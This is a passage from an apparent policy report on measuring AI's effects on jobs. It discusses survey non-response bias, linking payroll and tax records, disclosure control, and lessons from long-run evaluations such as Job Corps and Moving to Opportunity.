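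Now suppose the rates are 60 and 65 percent. The 5-point gap and the covariance are unchanged, but the response rate is 0.6125, so the error is only 1.5 points and 73.5 percent of respondents have jobs. The same gap produces an error almost four times as large at something like Britain's 2023 response rate as at a rate nearer the American one. A bigger sample would not reduce the error. If the agency in the first case approached 20,000 people, 2,250 of its 3,250 respondents would have jobs, which is still 69 percent.

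Agencies try to remove the bias by weighting. If too few young men respond, each one who does counts for more. But this corrects the employment rate only if employed young men are as likely to answer as young men without jobs. Otherwise, the agency needs outside evidence of who is working.

### Finding the missing workers

Payroll tax records can provide that evidence. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes how ONS matched survey cases from 2019 to 2025 to the records that employers send to the tax authority. ONS could then compare the number of people on a payroll implied by the survey with the number in the tax records. Comparing only the published totals would have been misleading, because the two sources define employees differently. For example, a company director might be on the firm's payroll but tell an interviewer that they are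 self-employed.

ONS found too few employees among survey respondents in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. Reweighting the responses to match payroll totals raised the estimated employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people, but made little difference for 2025. Because the bias changed direction, a fixed correction based on 2019 data would have made the 2021 figures less accurate.

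The findings partly support the Resolution Foundation's *Get Britain's Stats Working* (2024), which argued that the survey had understated job growth since 2019. ONS estimates a smaller bias than the foundation did, because some of the gap between the sources comes from their different definitions. ONS describes the work as a proof of concept and has not revised its official figures. The new weights had much less effect on estimated unemployment, presumably because payroll records don't show whether someone is looking for work or has retired.

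### When a better survey distorts the trend

In October 2026 the survey showed 29.9 million employees in the three months to August, 314,000 more than a year earlier, while payroll data showed a fall of 92,000 over the year. ONS considers payroll data the more reliable count of employees. It thinks improvements to the survey have probably inflated its growth figure temporarily, because higher payments and extra interviewers have led more people with jobs to take part.

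In the worked example, if the employed began to respond at 20 percent, like everyone else, the measured employment rate would rise from 69 to 75 percent without anyone finding a job. A far smaller shift could explain the conflict in October, when the sources differed by 406,000 employees, or about 1 percent of the working-age population. At a response rate of 25 percent, and before any weighting, the employed would only have to become about 1.3 percentage points more likely to respond, relative to everyone else. The distortion can also last, because each household stays in the survey for five interviews, so some changes in fieldwork take at least 15 months to fully affect the estimates.

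ONS's explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the payroll research, in which the survey needed almost no correction in 2025. If the survey was about right in mid-2025, better fieldwork should not have added many employees by mid-2026. The survey may now overcount employees, as it did in 2021, or the sources may have diverged for some other reason. The research ends in 2025, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

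The figures published in November also conflicted. In *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, an MP's account of the problem, Curtis (2026) notes that unemployment fell to 4.6 percent while benefit claims rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000. An economist looking for an early effect of AI on British employment in autumn 2026 could have found a rise or a fall, depending on the source.

### Adding questions about AI

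ONS can check its employment figures against payroll records, but it could not check answers about AI this way, because no government record shows who uses it. Suppose that 40 percent of workers use AI, and that 25 percent of them respond to the survey, compared with 20 percent of other workers. The survey would then show about 45 percent using AI, and ONS could not detect the error from the survey data.

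Moving the surveys online could create a gap of this kind, because people comfortable with computers are probably more likely both to fill in a web form and to use AI. Measured AI use would then jump when the new survey took over. As with the Census Bureau's reworded question, agencies can measure the jump only while the old and new versions are both running, so both would need the same AI questions. If agencies wait until after the switch to add those questions, they avoid the jump but lose years of baseline data.

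Survey designers would also have to decide who may answer the AI questions. In January to March 2026, another member of the household answered for 37 percent of people aged 16 and over, according to ONS. The survey covered 1,460 people aged 18 or 19, but only 183 of them answered for themselves. A parent usually knows whether their child has a job, but may not know whether the child uses a chatbot to do it. Many people look for a first job at these ages, so this group matters a good deal for tracking displacement. Accepting only first-hand answers to the AI questions would make the data more accurate, but the survey would lose more than a third of its sample for those questions.

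Reusing old answers causes a similar problem. It is reasonable for employment, because most people's situation does not change from one quarter to the next. But reused answers made up about 14 percent of the records in early 2026, and if AI use were spreading quickly, they would make the spread look slower than it was.

Britain's Plus survey has more room for AI questions than its Core survey, but only Core can show what later happens to the people who answer them. That will work only if ONS keeps Core short, because the earlier version lost respondents by asking too many questions. The best compromise is probably to put one or two AI questions in Core and leave the detail to Plus.

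Even Core will lose some of the people it is most important to follow. In the old survey, 30 percent of people whose households were first interviewed in July to September 2023 were economically inactive, meaning neither working nor looking for work, compared with 46 percent of those who answered all five times. Among people who started in early 2025, the shares were 28 and 36 percent. Those who drop out are more likely to be in their twenties or unemployed, so a young person who loses a job to AI may leave the survey before it can record whether they found another. ONS could avoid this by asking about AI at the first interview and then following people's jobs and pay through payroll records, which don't require anyone to keep answering.

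## Joining government records about people and firms

To follow a survey respondent through payroll records, an agency must match that person's survey answers to the wages their employers later report. Statisticians call this record linkage. It can produce matched employer-employee data, which show who works for which firm over time. With these data, an agency could see what a translator who lost a job this year earns in 2031. Denmark and the United States both have such data. Denmark links its records using a number that every resident has, while the US Census Bureau often has to work out which records belong to the same person.

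### From separate files to job histories

In the United States, linking records about people and firms starts with the wage reports that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices. Each quarter, employers must list every worker's name, Social Security number and wages so that officials can collect the tax that funds benefits and check claims against past earnings. Congress wrote this duty into federal law after a 1984 commission on government efficiency (Evermore and Raderman 2026, *The case for enhanced wage records*). The state systems now cover about 98.5 percent of civilian wage and salary jobs, according to the America First Policy Institute's *State Model Policy*. The Census Bureau obtains the records through separate agreements with the states.

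Before the bureau can join files, it has to make them comparable. One file may list a person as Bob Smith Jr. on Main Street and another may list the same person as Robert George Smith on Main St. *The Person Identification Validation System (PVS)* (Wagner and Layne, 2014) describes how the bureau's software splits names and addresses into parts, converts nicknames to full names, shortens "Street" to "ST" and blanks out joke or placeholder names such as "Queen of the House" and "Baby Girl".

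The software then looks for each person in a reference list built from Social Security records. The list includes every name and birth date recorded under each number, along with addresses from tax, Medicare and other files. If the incoming record has a Social Security number, as the wage records do, the software only checks that the other details fit. Otherwise it searches the list. When it finds the person, it attaches a protected identification key to the record. This code is as unique as a Social Security number but reveals nothing about its owner. Researchers can then join files by the key without seeing anyone's name.

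The bureau combines the state records in a database called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, which holds a history for each worker and firm. Suppose a worker's record shows $9,000 from a call centre in each of the first two quarters of a year, $3,000 in the third and nothing in the fourth. The worker has left the call centre and, if another employer reports wages under the same key, has found a new job. Most states do not collect hours, so the record cannot show whether the worker left in July or went part-time first. If a company gets a new tax number after a merger, the bureau has to connect it to the old one, or all the staff will seem to lose their jobs and start new ones in the same quarter.

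The bureau uses these histories to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give employment, hires, departures and earnings by industry, place and type of worker. Outsiders can use the underlying records only for approved projects. Agencies have good reason to be strict, because public opposition has ended some linkage projects, and the restrictions can even cover what researchers write. In *Employment Dynamic for Workers with Different College Degrees*, Dhamala, Kinsler and Pavan (2026) used university transcripts joined to the job histories to study how often graduates change jobs. They also examined how much the results depend on the bureau's estimates of workers' education, which are needed because employers do not report it. Anyone without an approved project can read only the paper's abstract.

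### One number in Denmark

Statistics Denmark can usually match records to people without guessing, because each resident has a personal number that the job, population and wealth registers all use. Researchers see only a coded version of this number, which serves the same purpose as the American key.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used this system to study AI chatbots. In late 2024 they used the digital mailbox that every Dane has to invite 115,000 workers to take a survey. The workers came from 11 occupations with high potential exposure to AI, such as accountants, journalists and software developers, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. Because the researchers had drawn the sample from the registers by personal number, they could match every respondent to monthly records of earnings, hours, occupation and industry going back to 2008.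 The survey recorded who actually used chatbots, so they could compare users with non-users, with more than a decade of earlier records as a baseline. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects on earnings and hours of more than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch.

Only about 22 percent of the people invited to the Danish survey replied, so its results could suffer from non-response bias as much as a British survey's could. But Statistics Denmark also holds the job records of the people who did not reply, and can use those records to weight the answers. Britain's ONS had to run a special matching exercise to make a similar check.

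Denmark's monthly job register covers employees but not self-employed people. The latest company accounts that Humlum and Vestergaard could use were from 2022, and they needed a survey because no register records who uses AI. The US Social Security number is similar to Denmark's personal identification number, but the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, does not ask for it.

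### Matching without a shared number

If two files share no identifying number, an agency has to judge how likely two records are to describe the same person. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the standard method, which the U.S. Census Bureau's software still follows.

Probabilistic record linkage uses two probabilities for each field, such as surname or sex. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people marry, move and make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) points to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each point doubles the odds that the pair is a true match.

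Suppose that two files each list the same one million people, and that a record from one agrees with a record from the other on everything but postcode:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Agrees | +9.89 |
| Sex | 0.98 | 0.5 | Agrees | +0.97 |
| Birth year | 0.97 | 0.0125 | Agrees | +6.28 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0001 | Disagrees | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | +14.82 |

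A pair that scores 14.82 has only about a 3 percent chance of being a match. The score multiplies the odds of a match by about 28,900, but the two files contain a trillion possible pairs and only a million true ones, so the odds for a pair picked at random are about one in a million. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.029. The probability is this low because, among a million people, about six other people will share any given person's surname, sex and birth year while living in a different postcode. If the records also agree on the day and month of birth (*m* 0.97, *u* 0.00274), the score rises by 8.47 points, the odds to about 10 to 1, and the match probability to about 91 percent.

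A shared postcode would have added 12.97 points instead of subtracting 2.32. The match probability would then have been 99.9 percent even without the day and month of birth. This is why people who have recently moved are much harder to match.

Fellegi and Sunter recommended two cut-off scores for pairs of records. The agency links pairs above the upper score, rejects pairs below the lower one and has a clerk review the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided. In routine work the Census Bureau uses a single cut-off. Lowering it finds more true matches but also more false ones, and false links make real effects look smaller. If 9 percent of links join a survey answer about AI to a stranger's wages, a true pay gap of 10 percent between AI users and other workers will look like a gap of about 9 percent.

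The scores also assume that chance agreements are independent, which is often untrue within families. Twin sisters who live together share a surname, sex, date of birth and postcode. On the figures above, the method would give a probability of more than 99.999 percent that they are the same person. Comparing first names usually prevents this mistake, but the records of two relatives with the same name can still be wrongly matched.

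Comparing every possible pair of records could take a trillion comparisons, so agencies sort the files into blocks, such as people with the same postcode, and compare records only within a block. They then sort the unmatched records by another characteristic and compare again. The Census Bureau starts with addresses, then uses names and dates of birth, and then looks at people who used to live with someone it has already matched. Two records for the same person or firm are never compared if they never fall in the same block.

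### Who fails to match

The Census Bureau cannot match everyone, and the people it misses differ from those it matches. *The Nature of the Bias When Studying Only Linkable Person Records* (Bond, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports the share of American Community Survey records that received a key in 2009 and in 2010, when the bureau tested an improved version of its software.

| Group | 2009 | 2010 |
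|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 88.1% | 92.6% |
| US-born citizens | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Non-citizens | 56.7% | 78.2% |
| People who speak English poorly | 58.3% | 77.0% |
| Hispanic people | 74.4% | 87.1% |
| People in poverty | 79.1% | 88.5% |
| People who moved 1–3 months earlier | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| Aged 19–24 | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Aged 55–64 | 92.8% | 94.2% |

Some of these people are not in the reference list, or appear there under an old address. Others give their names in different forms. Hispanic respondents, for example, may give both parents' surnames, which software can easily misread. The 2010 test added new ways to search, along with records of people who pay tax without a Social Security number. This probably explains much of the improvement among non-citizens. Even so, people aged 19 to 24, many of whom are looking for a first job, had the lowest match rate of any age group in 2010.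 The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports that in 2020, people in shared accommodation such as care homes, prisons and student halls were less than half as likely as everyone else to be linked to administrative data.

Missed matches cause the same kind of error as missing survey answers. If half the workers in an occupation are US-born and half are non-citizens, and 2 percent of the US-born workers and 10 percent of the non-citizens lose their jobs to AI, the true job loss is 6 percent. Linked data would show 5.6 percent with 2010 match rates and 5.1 percent with 2009 match rates.

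Errors of that size would not hide a large harm, but the error grows if the harm makes people harder to match. Someone who loses a job, for example, may move in with relatives. If 10 percent of a group lose their jobs, and the agency can match 80 percent of them but 93 percent of everyone else, the linked data will show a job loss rate of 8.7 percent. An agency can avoid this by assigning the key at a person's first interview, since the key stays the same however often the person moves.

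The problem persists in more recent data. Raze, Perales and Landivar (2026), in *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data*, studied two large household surveys from 2005 to 2022 and found that people who could be matched reported higher average earnings than wage earners as a whole. Studies that keep only matched records will therefore tend to overstate pay.

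The usual remedy is weighting. A person who had a 78 percent chance of getting a key counts as 1/0.78, or about 1.3 people. This can reduce the error but does not always remove it. In a 2024 presentation of the work, Raze and colleagues reported that weights based only on sex, race, ethnicity and age made the error worse for Hispanic workers. A fuller set of weights also used citizenship, English ability, education and recent moves, but most of these are recorded only in surveys, so an agency working from administrative records alone may have only the cruder weights.

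### What confidentiality costs

Even when the records match, an agency cannot publish everything they show. Suppose a county has two translation firms, with 12 and 30 employees. If the Census Bureau published the total of 42, each owner could subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs. The bureau would have to withhold the total. It might also have to withhold the figure for a neighbouring county, because a reader could otherwise work out the missing figure by subtracting the published counties from the state total. Agencies call such measures disclosure control.

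The share of figures that must be withheld to protect privacy rises quickly with detail. A state with 3 million employees might want figures for 565 occupations in 40 counties and 8 age groups. That makes 180,800 figures a quarter, with an average of about 17 workers behind each. Many would describe only one or two people, and the state could not safely publish them. Small occupations and rural counties would lose the most figures. The biweekly business survey already loses many of its figures on AI use in this way, although it breaks them down only by state.

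An agency can instead blur the figures, for example by multiplying each firm's employment by a secret number close to 1 and using the same number every quarter. If the number is 1.07, a firm that shrinks from 100 workers to 90 appears to shrink from 107 to about 96. This distorts the firm's size but preserves its 10 percent decline, which suits a system designed to track change. Figures that depend on one or two firms are still risky to publish.

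Researchers with approved projects can work with the full records in secure centres but can publish only their overall results. An estimate that AI reduced hiring by 3 percent across 50,000 firms reveals nothing about any one firm, so disclosure control harms causal studies less than it harms published tables. It does delay publication, because the bureau has to check results before they leave the centre. In July 2025, Hout, Grusky and Martin-Caughey reported in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database* that their latest results were still in disclosure review.

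### What the American files leave out

The most serious gap for tracking AI is that most state wage records omit workers' occupations. They identify the employer's industry, but that is a poor substitute. If a bank replaces 50 programmers with 50 branch staff, its employment and industry stay the same. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) describes a similar problem in the 1990s, when American manufacturers moved so many production jobs to outside staffing firms that factory production work could appear to have grown or shrunk depending on whether those jobs were counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly estimates of employment by occupation, but each estimate combines three years of survey answers, so the estimates can measure change only over three-year periods.

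Self-employed people are also missing, because they have no employer to report their wages. If a magazine stops buying drawings from ten freelance illustrators and uses an image generator instead, no payroll record changes. Freelancers may be among the first people to lose work to AI, since a client can stop ordering without laying anyone off.

The wage records don't show which firms use AI either. Goldschlag recommends joining them to the Census Bureau's business surveys. This should be easier than matching people, because the bureau draws its survey samples from its own list of employers. The compulsory Annual Business Survey would work better for this than the biweekly survey if it included the AI questions every year.

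The lag of about three quarters in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators matters less. Goldschlag considers the figures timely enough that agencies would not need to buy data from private payroll companies.

### Proposed repairs

Washington State addressed the missing occupations with a 2020 law, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2308*, which requires employers to give each worker's occupation code or job title in their quarterly wage report. One of the legislature's stated reasons was to judge whether job training works. The state's *Standard occupational code reporting* page gives the start date as the last quarter of 2022, but employers did not have to comply until the first quarter of 2024, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *About SOC codes*.

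Under the Washington Employment Security Department's *WSR 22-21-094* (2022), employers who leave out the occupation codes first get a warning letter and later a penalty of $75 to $250, and the state penalises them only if they left the codes out knowingly. If a worker has several duties, the employer reports the one that needs the most skill. Employers can also copy the codes from the previous quarter. A legal secretary who now spends the day checking letters drafted by AI will therefore probably keep the same code. The data should show whether the number of legal secretaries is falling, but not how their work is changing.

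Officials in other states told Evermore and Raderman that some employers list all their staff under one occupation, such as recording a hospital's cleaners and nurses as doctors, or report everyone as working at headquarters. Asking employers for job titles and having software choose the codes may help. It is also unclear how many states collect extra information, such as hours, occupation or place of work. The America First Policy Institute counts about half the states as collecting some. But of the 16 states that answered Evermore and Raderman, six said they collected less than the researchers had thought, or nothing extra at all.

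Extending the rule to the whole country would be slow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) explains that the federal government has little direct control over what states collect, so it would have to pass a law, offer money or publish a standard for states to adopt. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department write common standards, and payroll companies dislike having different rules in each state. Federal funding for the state offices has fallen by a third since the mid-2000s, after inflation. Washington State took about four years to go from law to data. Its figures begin more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they provide no earlier baseline. Alaska has collected workers' occupations since the 1980s, but few states have a similar economy.

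A federal form could record workers' occupations in the same way nationwide. Bloomberg Tax's *Latest 2026 Form W-2 Draft Allows 2 Occupation Codes* (2025) reported that a draft of the 2026 Form W-2, the yearly wage statement that employers send to workers and the government, has a box for occupation codes. But the codes cover only jobs that customarily receive tips, such as waiting tables, and few of those jobs have high potential exposure to AI. Congress could extend the box to all workers, but the data would not cover earlier years.

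Income tax returns can supply that history, because people already write their occupation on them. The tax authority makes no statistical use of these answers, which are short and have no standard wording. Beckhusen, Bryant and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Scale, High Quality U.S. Occupational Database*, matched electronic returns for 2018 to answers from the 2019 American Community Survey. Scoring the similarity of the two answers by their letters worked badly. "Lawyer" and "Attorney" scored 29 out of 100, while "Paralegal" and "Paramedic" scored 56. The researchers instead compared meanings, using a language model trained on survey answers that the Census Bureau had already sorted into 565 occupation codes. About half of the paired answers were similar in meaning, and about a third were high-quality matches.

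Those results are too weak for tracking individual careers. A person who writes "secretary" one year and "admin" the next may seem to have changed occupation. Coding errors also make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose employment falls by 10 percent in exposed occupations and not at all in others. If the two groups are the same size and the coding puts a fifth of each in the other, the data would show falls of 8 and 2 percent, so a 10-point gap would look like 6 points.

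Still, unlike the Washington rule, tax returns include self-employed people who file, and they go back many years. Beckhusen and colleagues plan to code the returns for 2011 to 2018, well before ChatGPT. The safest use would be to take each person's occupation from before AI arrived and then follow their earnings, so that later changes in wording cannot affect the result. However, people with very low incomes may not file, and a return covers a whole year without showing which job the occupation refers to.

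The National Directory of New Hires could address the delay. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the reports to the directory at least twice a month. A hire on 2 March should reach it by early April, while the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for that quarter will not appear until about the end of the year. Goldschlag proposes joining the two. But Congress created the directory to help collect child support, and it does not give occupations. Until wage records or tax returns supply them, the directory could show that a firm had stopped hiring but not which jobs it had stopped filling.

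## Establishing cause over many years: lessons from social program evaluation

Better records would let an agency see that a publisher had bought AI software and then stopped hiring junior translators, but not whether the publisher would have stopped anyway. Governments have the same problem judging whether job training, housing aid or smaller classes help, and since at least the 1970s they have paid for experiments to find out. Researchers have followed the people in some of these experiments for about twenty years, long enough to see which early results lasted.

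### Two ways to estimate what would have happened

Random assignment means drawing lots to decide who gets a programme. The people who lose the draw form the control group. Because only luck separates the two groups, they should be alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured, such as determination. If one group later earns more than the other, and the gap is too large to be chance, the programme caused it. The National Supported Work Demonstration, an American job programme of the mid-1970s, assigned places this way. The women who won a place had earned an average of $393 in the previous year, and those who lost had earned $395 (LaLonde, 1986, *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*).

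Often nobody has drawn lots. Difference-in-differences is the usual substitute. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (*T₁* − *T₀*) − (*C₁* − *C₀*)

Here *T₀* and *T₁* are the affected group's average outcome before and after the change, and *C₀* and *C₁* are the comparison group's. The formula uses only how much each average moved, so it doesn't matter if one group was always poorer than the other. The method assumes that both averages would have moved by the same amount without the change, so the estimate can be wrong if the groups were already heading in different directions. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but no data can show whether they would have continued to do so without the change.

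### A test of the substitute

LaLonde used the Supported Work experiment to test how well such substitutes perform. The programme guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to people who had struggled to find one, including long-term welfare recipients, former drug addicts and school dropouts. It ran in ten places, with 6,616 people in its treatment and control groups. LaLonde replaced the control group with comparison groups from national surveys and calculated what an economist without a control group would have concluded. The table gives the women's average yearly earnings in 1982 dollars and applies the formula to them.

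| Group | 1975 | 1979 | Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the programme | $895 | $4,670 | +$3,775 | |
| Control group | $877 | $3,819 | +$2,942 | About $830 |
| Women heading households, national survey | $7,303 | $8,016 | +$713 | About $3,100 |
| Those of them on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976 | $937 | $1,602 | +$665 | About $3,100 |

Using the survey groups for comparison makes the programme's effect look almost four times as large as it was. The control group's earnings more than quadrupled without any help, because the experiment had enrolled its members at a low point. Two years before the programme, women in both the treatment and control groups had been earning more than twice as much as in the year just before it. People often apply for training after a run of bad luck, and many would have recovered anyway. A cross-section of women heading households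 would not show a similar recovery, so the formula counts that recovery as an effect of the programme.

Choosing poorer women for comparison did not solve the problem. The women in the last row had about the same schooling and 1975 earnings as the trainees, and estimates based on them passed every check LaLonde could run without the experiment. But they were older, averaging 41 against the trainees' 33, and few of them recovered. For the men, the experimental estimate was a gain of $886, while difference-in-differences estimates ranged from a loss of $1,637 to a gain of $1,714, depending on the comparison group. Most of these were imprecise enough to be consistent with the experimental estimate, but an economist without the experiment could not have known which to discard.

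LaLonde had only one calendar year of earnings from before the programme, which ruled out several methods that need a longer history. Those methods might have done better, and methods that used earlier earnings came closer to the truth than those that compared people in a single year. This is a strong argument for long baselines. With ten years of earlier earnings, a researcher can see whether people's earnings were unusually low when they joined. This was possible in the Danish chatbot study because its job records went back to 2008.

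### Effects that appeared late

Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity, which enrolled 4,604 poor families living in public housing in five cities. A lottery put them into three groups. One group received vouchers that paid part of the rent on a private flat, but only in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10 percent. Another received vouchers they could use anywhere, and the control group received none. Early studies found that adults who moved had better mental and physical health, but found no effect on the earnings of adults or older children.

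Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the experiment's files to federal tax records up to 2012, 14 to 18 years after the lottery. By then the youngest children in their sample were 21. Among children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, the offer of a voucher for low-poverty neighborhoods raised yearly income by $1,624. Only 48 percent of the families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was about twice as large, at $3,477, or 31 percent. Children aged 13 to 18 at the time gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the move disrupted their friendships. When the researchers used only data up to 2008 and did not separate children by age, they too found no effect.

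Anyone who splits a sample into enough groups will eventually find one that seems to have benefited. Chetty and colleagues were partly protected against this because a separate study of more than five million families had already led them to expect larger gains for younger children. They also tested whether luck could explain the results, allowing for all the subgroups that researchers had examined, and found that it probably could not. Had the vouchers done nothing for the younger children, the chance of such results would have been below 1 percent. But children who moved earlier also spent longer in the better neighbourhood, so the experiment can't show whether they gained from moving young or from staying longer.

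Tennessee's class-size experiment, Project STAR, had a less clear result. In the 1980s it randomly assigned 11,571 pupils and their teachers to classes within their schools, from kindergarten to third grade (roughly ages 5 to 9). Small classes had 13 to 17 children and ordinary ones 22 to 25. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) linked the pupils to administrative records and found that pupils from small classes were more likely to go to college. It did not detect an effect on earnings at age 27, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

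They had more success when they compared all the classrooms, whatever their size. They judged the quality of a child's class by the other pupils' test scores at the end of it. Children randomly assigned to better classes went on to earn more as adults, although their advantage in test scores had faded within a few years. J-PAL's *The Effects of Kindergarten Classroom on Earnings in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives a possible reason. Kindergarten quality had no significant effect on test scores by eighth grade, but it did improve non-cognitive skills, such as effort and behaviour, which accounted for more of the later rise in earnings than test scores did. An evaluator who looked only at test scores and stopped at eighth grade would have concluded that the benefits had disappeared. However, classmates' scores reflect the teacher, the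 other children and luck, so the finding gives schools little guidance on what made a class good.

### Job Corps in survey answers and tax records

In Job Corps, by contrast, the gains appeared early and then vanished. Job Corps is the largest American training programme for disadvantaged young people. It takes people aged 16 to 24, most of whom live at a training centre for several months. From late 1994 to early 1996, almost every eligible applicant in the country, nearly 81,000 people, went into a lottery. The lottery barred 5,977 of them from Job Corps for three years, and the researchers compared this control group with 9,409 of those allowed to enrol.

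The researchers interviewed both groups for four years and obtained Social Security Administration earnings records covering a longer period. *National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2006) shows that the two sources gave different results for the same years. The table gives the effect on average earnings per eligible applicant, in 1995 dollars.

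| Year | Survey answers | Earnings records |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | −$584 | −$178 |
| 1997 | +$292 | +$175 |
| 1998 | +$972 | +$222 |
| 1999 | No survey | +$43 |
| 2001 | No survey | +$56 |
| 2004 | No survey | −$18 |

Earnings fell at first because many of the young people were in training instead of working. In 1998 the gain was 10 percent in the survey and 4 percent in the earnings records. The interviews then ended, and the records showed effects close to zero over the next six years. If a government had paid only for the survey, its final result would have been the 10 percent gain.

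About a quarter of the 1998 gap came from non-response bias. Around 80 percent of the people approached for the 48-month interview took part. In the earnings records for 1998, the programme group earned about $400 more than the control group among people who answered, but about $500 less among people who did not. Training is unlikely to have harmed only the people who missed the interview, so the programme group's respondents were probably somewhat better placed to begin with than the control group's. The usual checks did not reveal this, since the two groups had similar response rates and backgrounds, and reweighting the answers made no difference.

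The rest of the gap came from what the two sources record. People reported about 75 percent more income to interviewers than employers reported to the government. Some of the difference was probably cash work that employers didn't declare, and some came from people overstating their hours. *Do Administrative Records and Survey Data Yield Similar Impact Estimates on Earnings?* (Schochet, 2014) concludes that it is difficult to say which source is more accurate for poor young workers. Relying on payroll data alone to track displacement could therefore be misleading, since people who lose regular work may turn to casual jobs that the data miss.

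*National Job Corps Study* (Schochet 2018) extended the comparison to 2015. About 64 percent of each group had a job with an employer that year. For people who had applied at ages 20 to 24, the programme seemed to raise employment by 4.2 percentage points, though the result met only the looser of two common statistical standards. A later journal article emphasised this result, and Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews such claims, criticised the article's abstract for presenting the findings as positive. There is some support for a lasting gain, because older applicants had also done better in the nine-year data and had stayed in the programme longer. But the same table shows a statistically stronger loss of 4.6 points in 2013 and 2014 for people who had applied at 18 or 19. Few people would conclude from this that Job Corps had harmed these applicants for twenty years, so it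 seems wise to treat the gain with some caution as well.

### What made long follow-up possible

These studies could follow people for many years because their organisers recorded identifying details at the start. Before the lottery, the housing department collected Social Security numbers for 90 percent of the people Chetty and colleagues wanted to follow, and the researchers matched 99 percent of the valid numbers to tax records. The match rate was the same in every group. If officials had asked for the numbers afterwards, families with vouchers would probably have been easier to find and more willing to help, and the groups would no longer have been comparable.

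The best time to ask participants for permission to link their records is when the lottery is held. Asking twenty years later means tracing everyone again, and only the people who can be found can agree. The organisers also have to keep the list of who won and who lost. Tax records don't show who received a housing voucher in 1995, so without the housing department's files, researchers could not have used the later income data to measure the vouchers' effect.

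Interviews are much harder to sustain. In Supported Work, 79 percent of the people due for a nine-month interview completed it, but only 70 percent of those due for a 27-month interview did. Money also ran short, so administrators scheduled the 27-month interview for just 65 percent of participants, and a 36-month interview for 24 percent of those outside the welfare group. They chose whom to interview at random, so the cuts made the results less precise but did not distort them. LaLonde could use only 297 of the 2,083 men in the programme group, partly because some had been in the programme at dates that did not suit the analysis. Job Corps researchers, by contrast, had usable Social Security numbers for 15,138 of the 15,301 people in their full sample, and could add years of earnings data at little cost.

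Records also limit what researchers can study. The Social Security Administration would not release anyone's earnings, so it ran the Job Corps researchers' programs itself and returned the results. For the twenty-year study, the Treasury allowed only a few subgroups. Schochet used them to study differences by age, so the study left open whether men and women had fared differently. Researchers also cannot link to records that were never made. *The effect of smaller classes on infection-related school absence*, a later study using Project STAR, reports that the experiment had recorded no absences in second grade.

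### Predicting the long run from early results

Twenty years is too long to wait for a decision about AI. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed a way to shorten the wait by predicting a long-run outcome from several short-run ones. Their method has two steps. First, researchers use older data, in which they can already see how people's lives turned out, to learn how the early outcomes relate to the later one:

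*h*(*S*) = average of *Y* among people with early outcomes *S*

Here *S* is a set of early outcomes, such as employment in each of the first six quarters, and *Y* is the long-run outcome, such as earnings ten years on. The number *h*(*S*) is the surrogate index. The researchers then calculate it for everyone in the new study, whose long-run outcomes are still unknown, and compare the groups:

effect on *Y* ≈ average *h*(*S*) in the affected group − average *h*(*S*) in the comparison group

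Suppose an accountancy body gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its trainees. In records of earlier trainees, those who had a job after a year earned $6,000 a year more ten years later than those who did not, and each extra point on a professional exam was associated with another $100 a year. After a year, the trainees with the assistant are 2 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others, but score 5 points lower on the exam, taken without AI. The predicted effect on their pay ten years later is 0.02 × $6,000 − 5 × $100, or a loss of $380 a year. Based on employment alone, the predicted effect would have been a gain of $120 a year.

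Athey and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in California that offered welfare recipients job training and help in finding work. They could predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half. The prediction's standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of an estimate using all nine years of data. This was a fairly easy test, because the early and late outcomes were both employment, and the first year and a half makes up a sixth of the nine-year average.

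The method needs two assumptions. The first is that the programme affects the long-run outcome only through the early outcomes in the index. If the accountancy trainees also had less contact with senior colleagues, and this held back their careers without showing up in jobs or exam marks, the index would miss that harm. Project STAR shows why the choice of early outcomes matters. Eighth-grade test scores alone would have predicted no benefit from a good kindergarten class, while an index that included behaviour might have predicted one.

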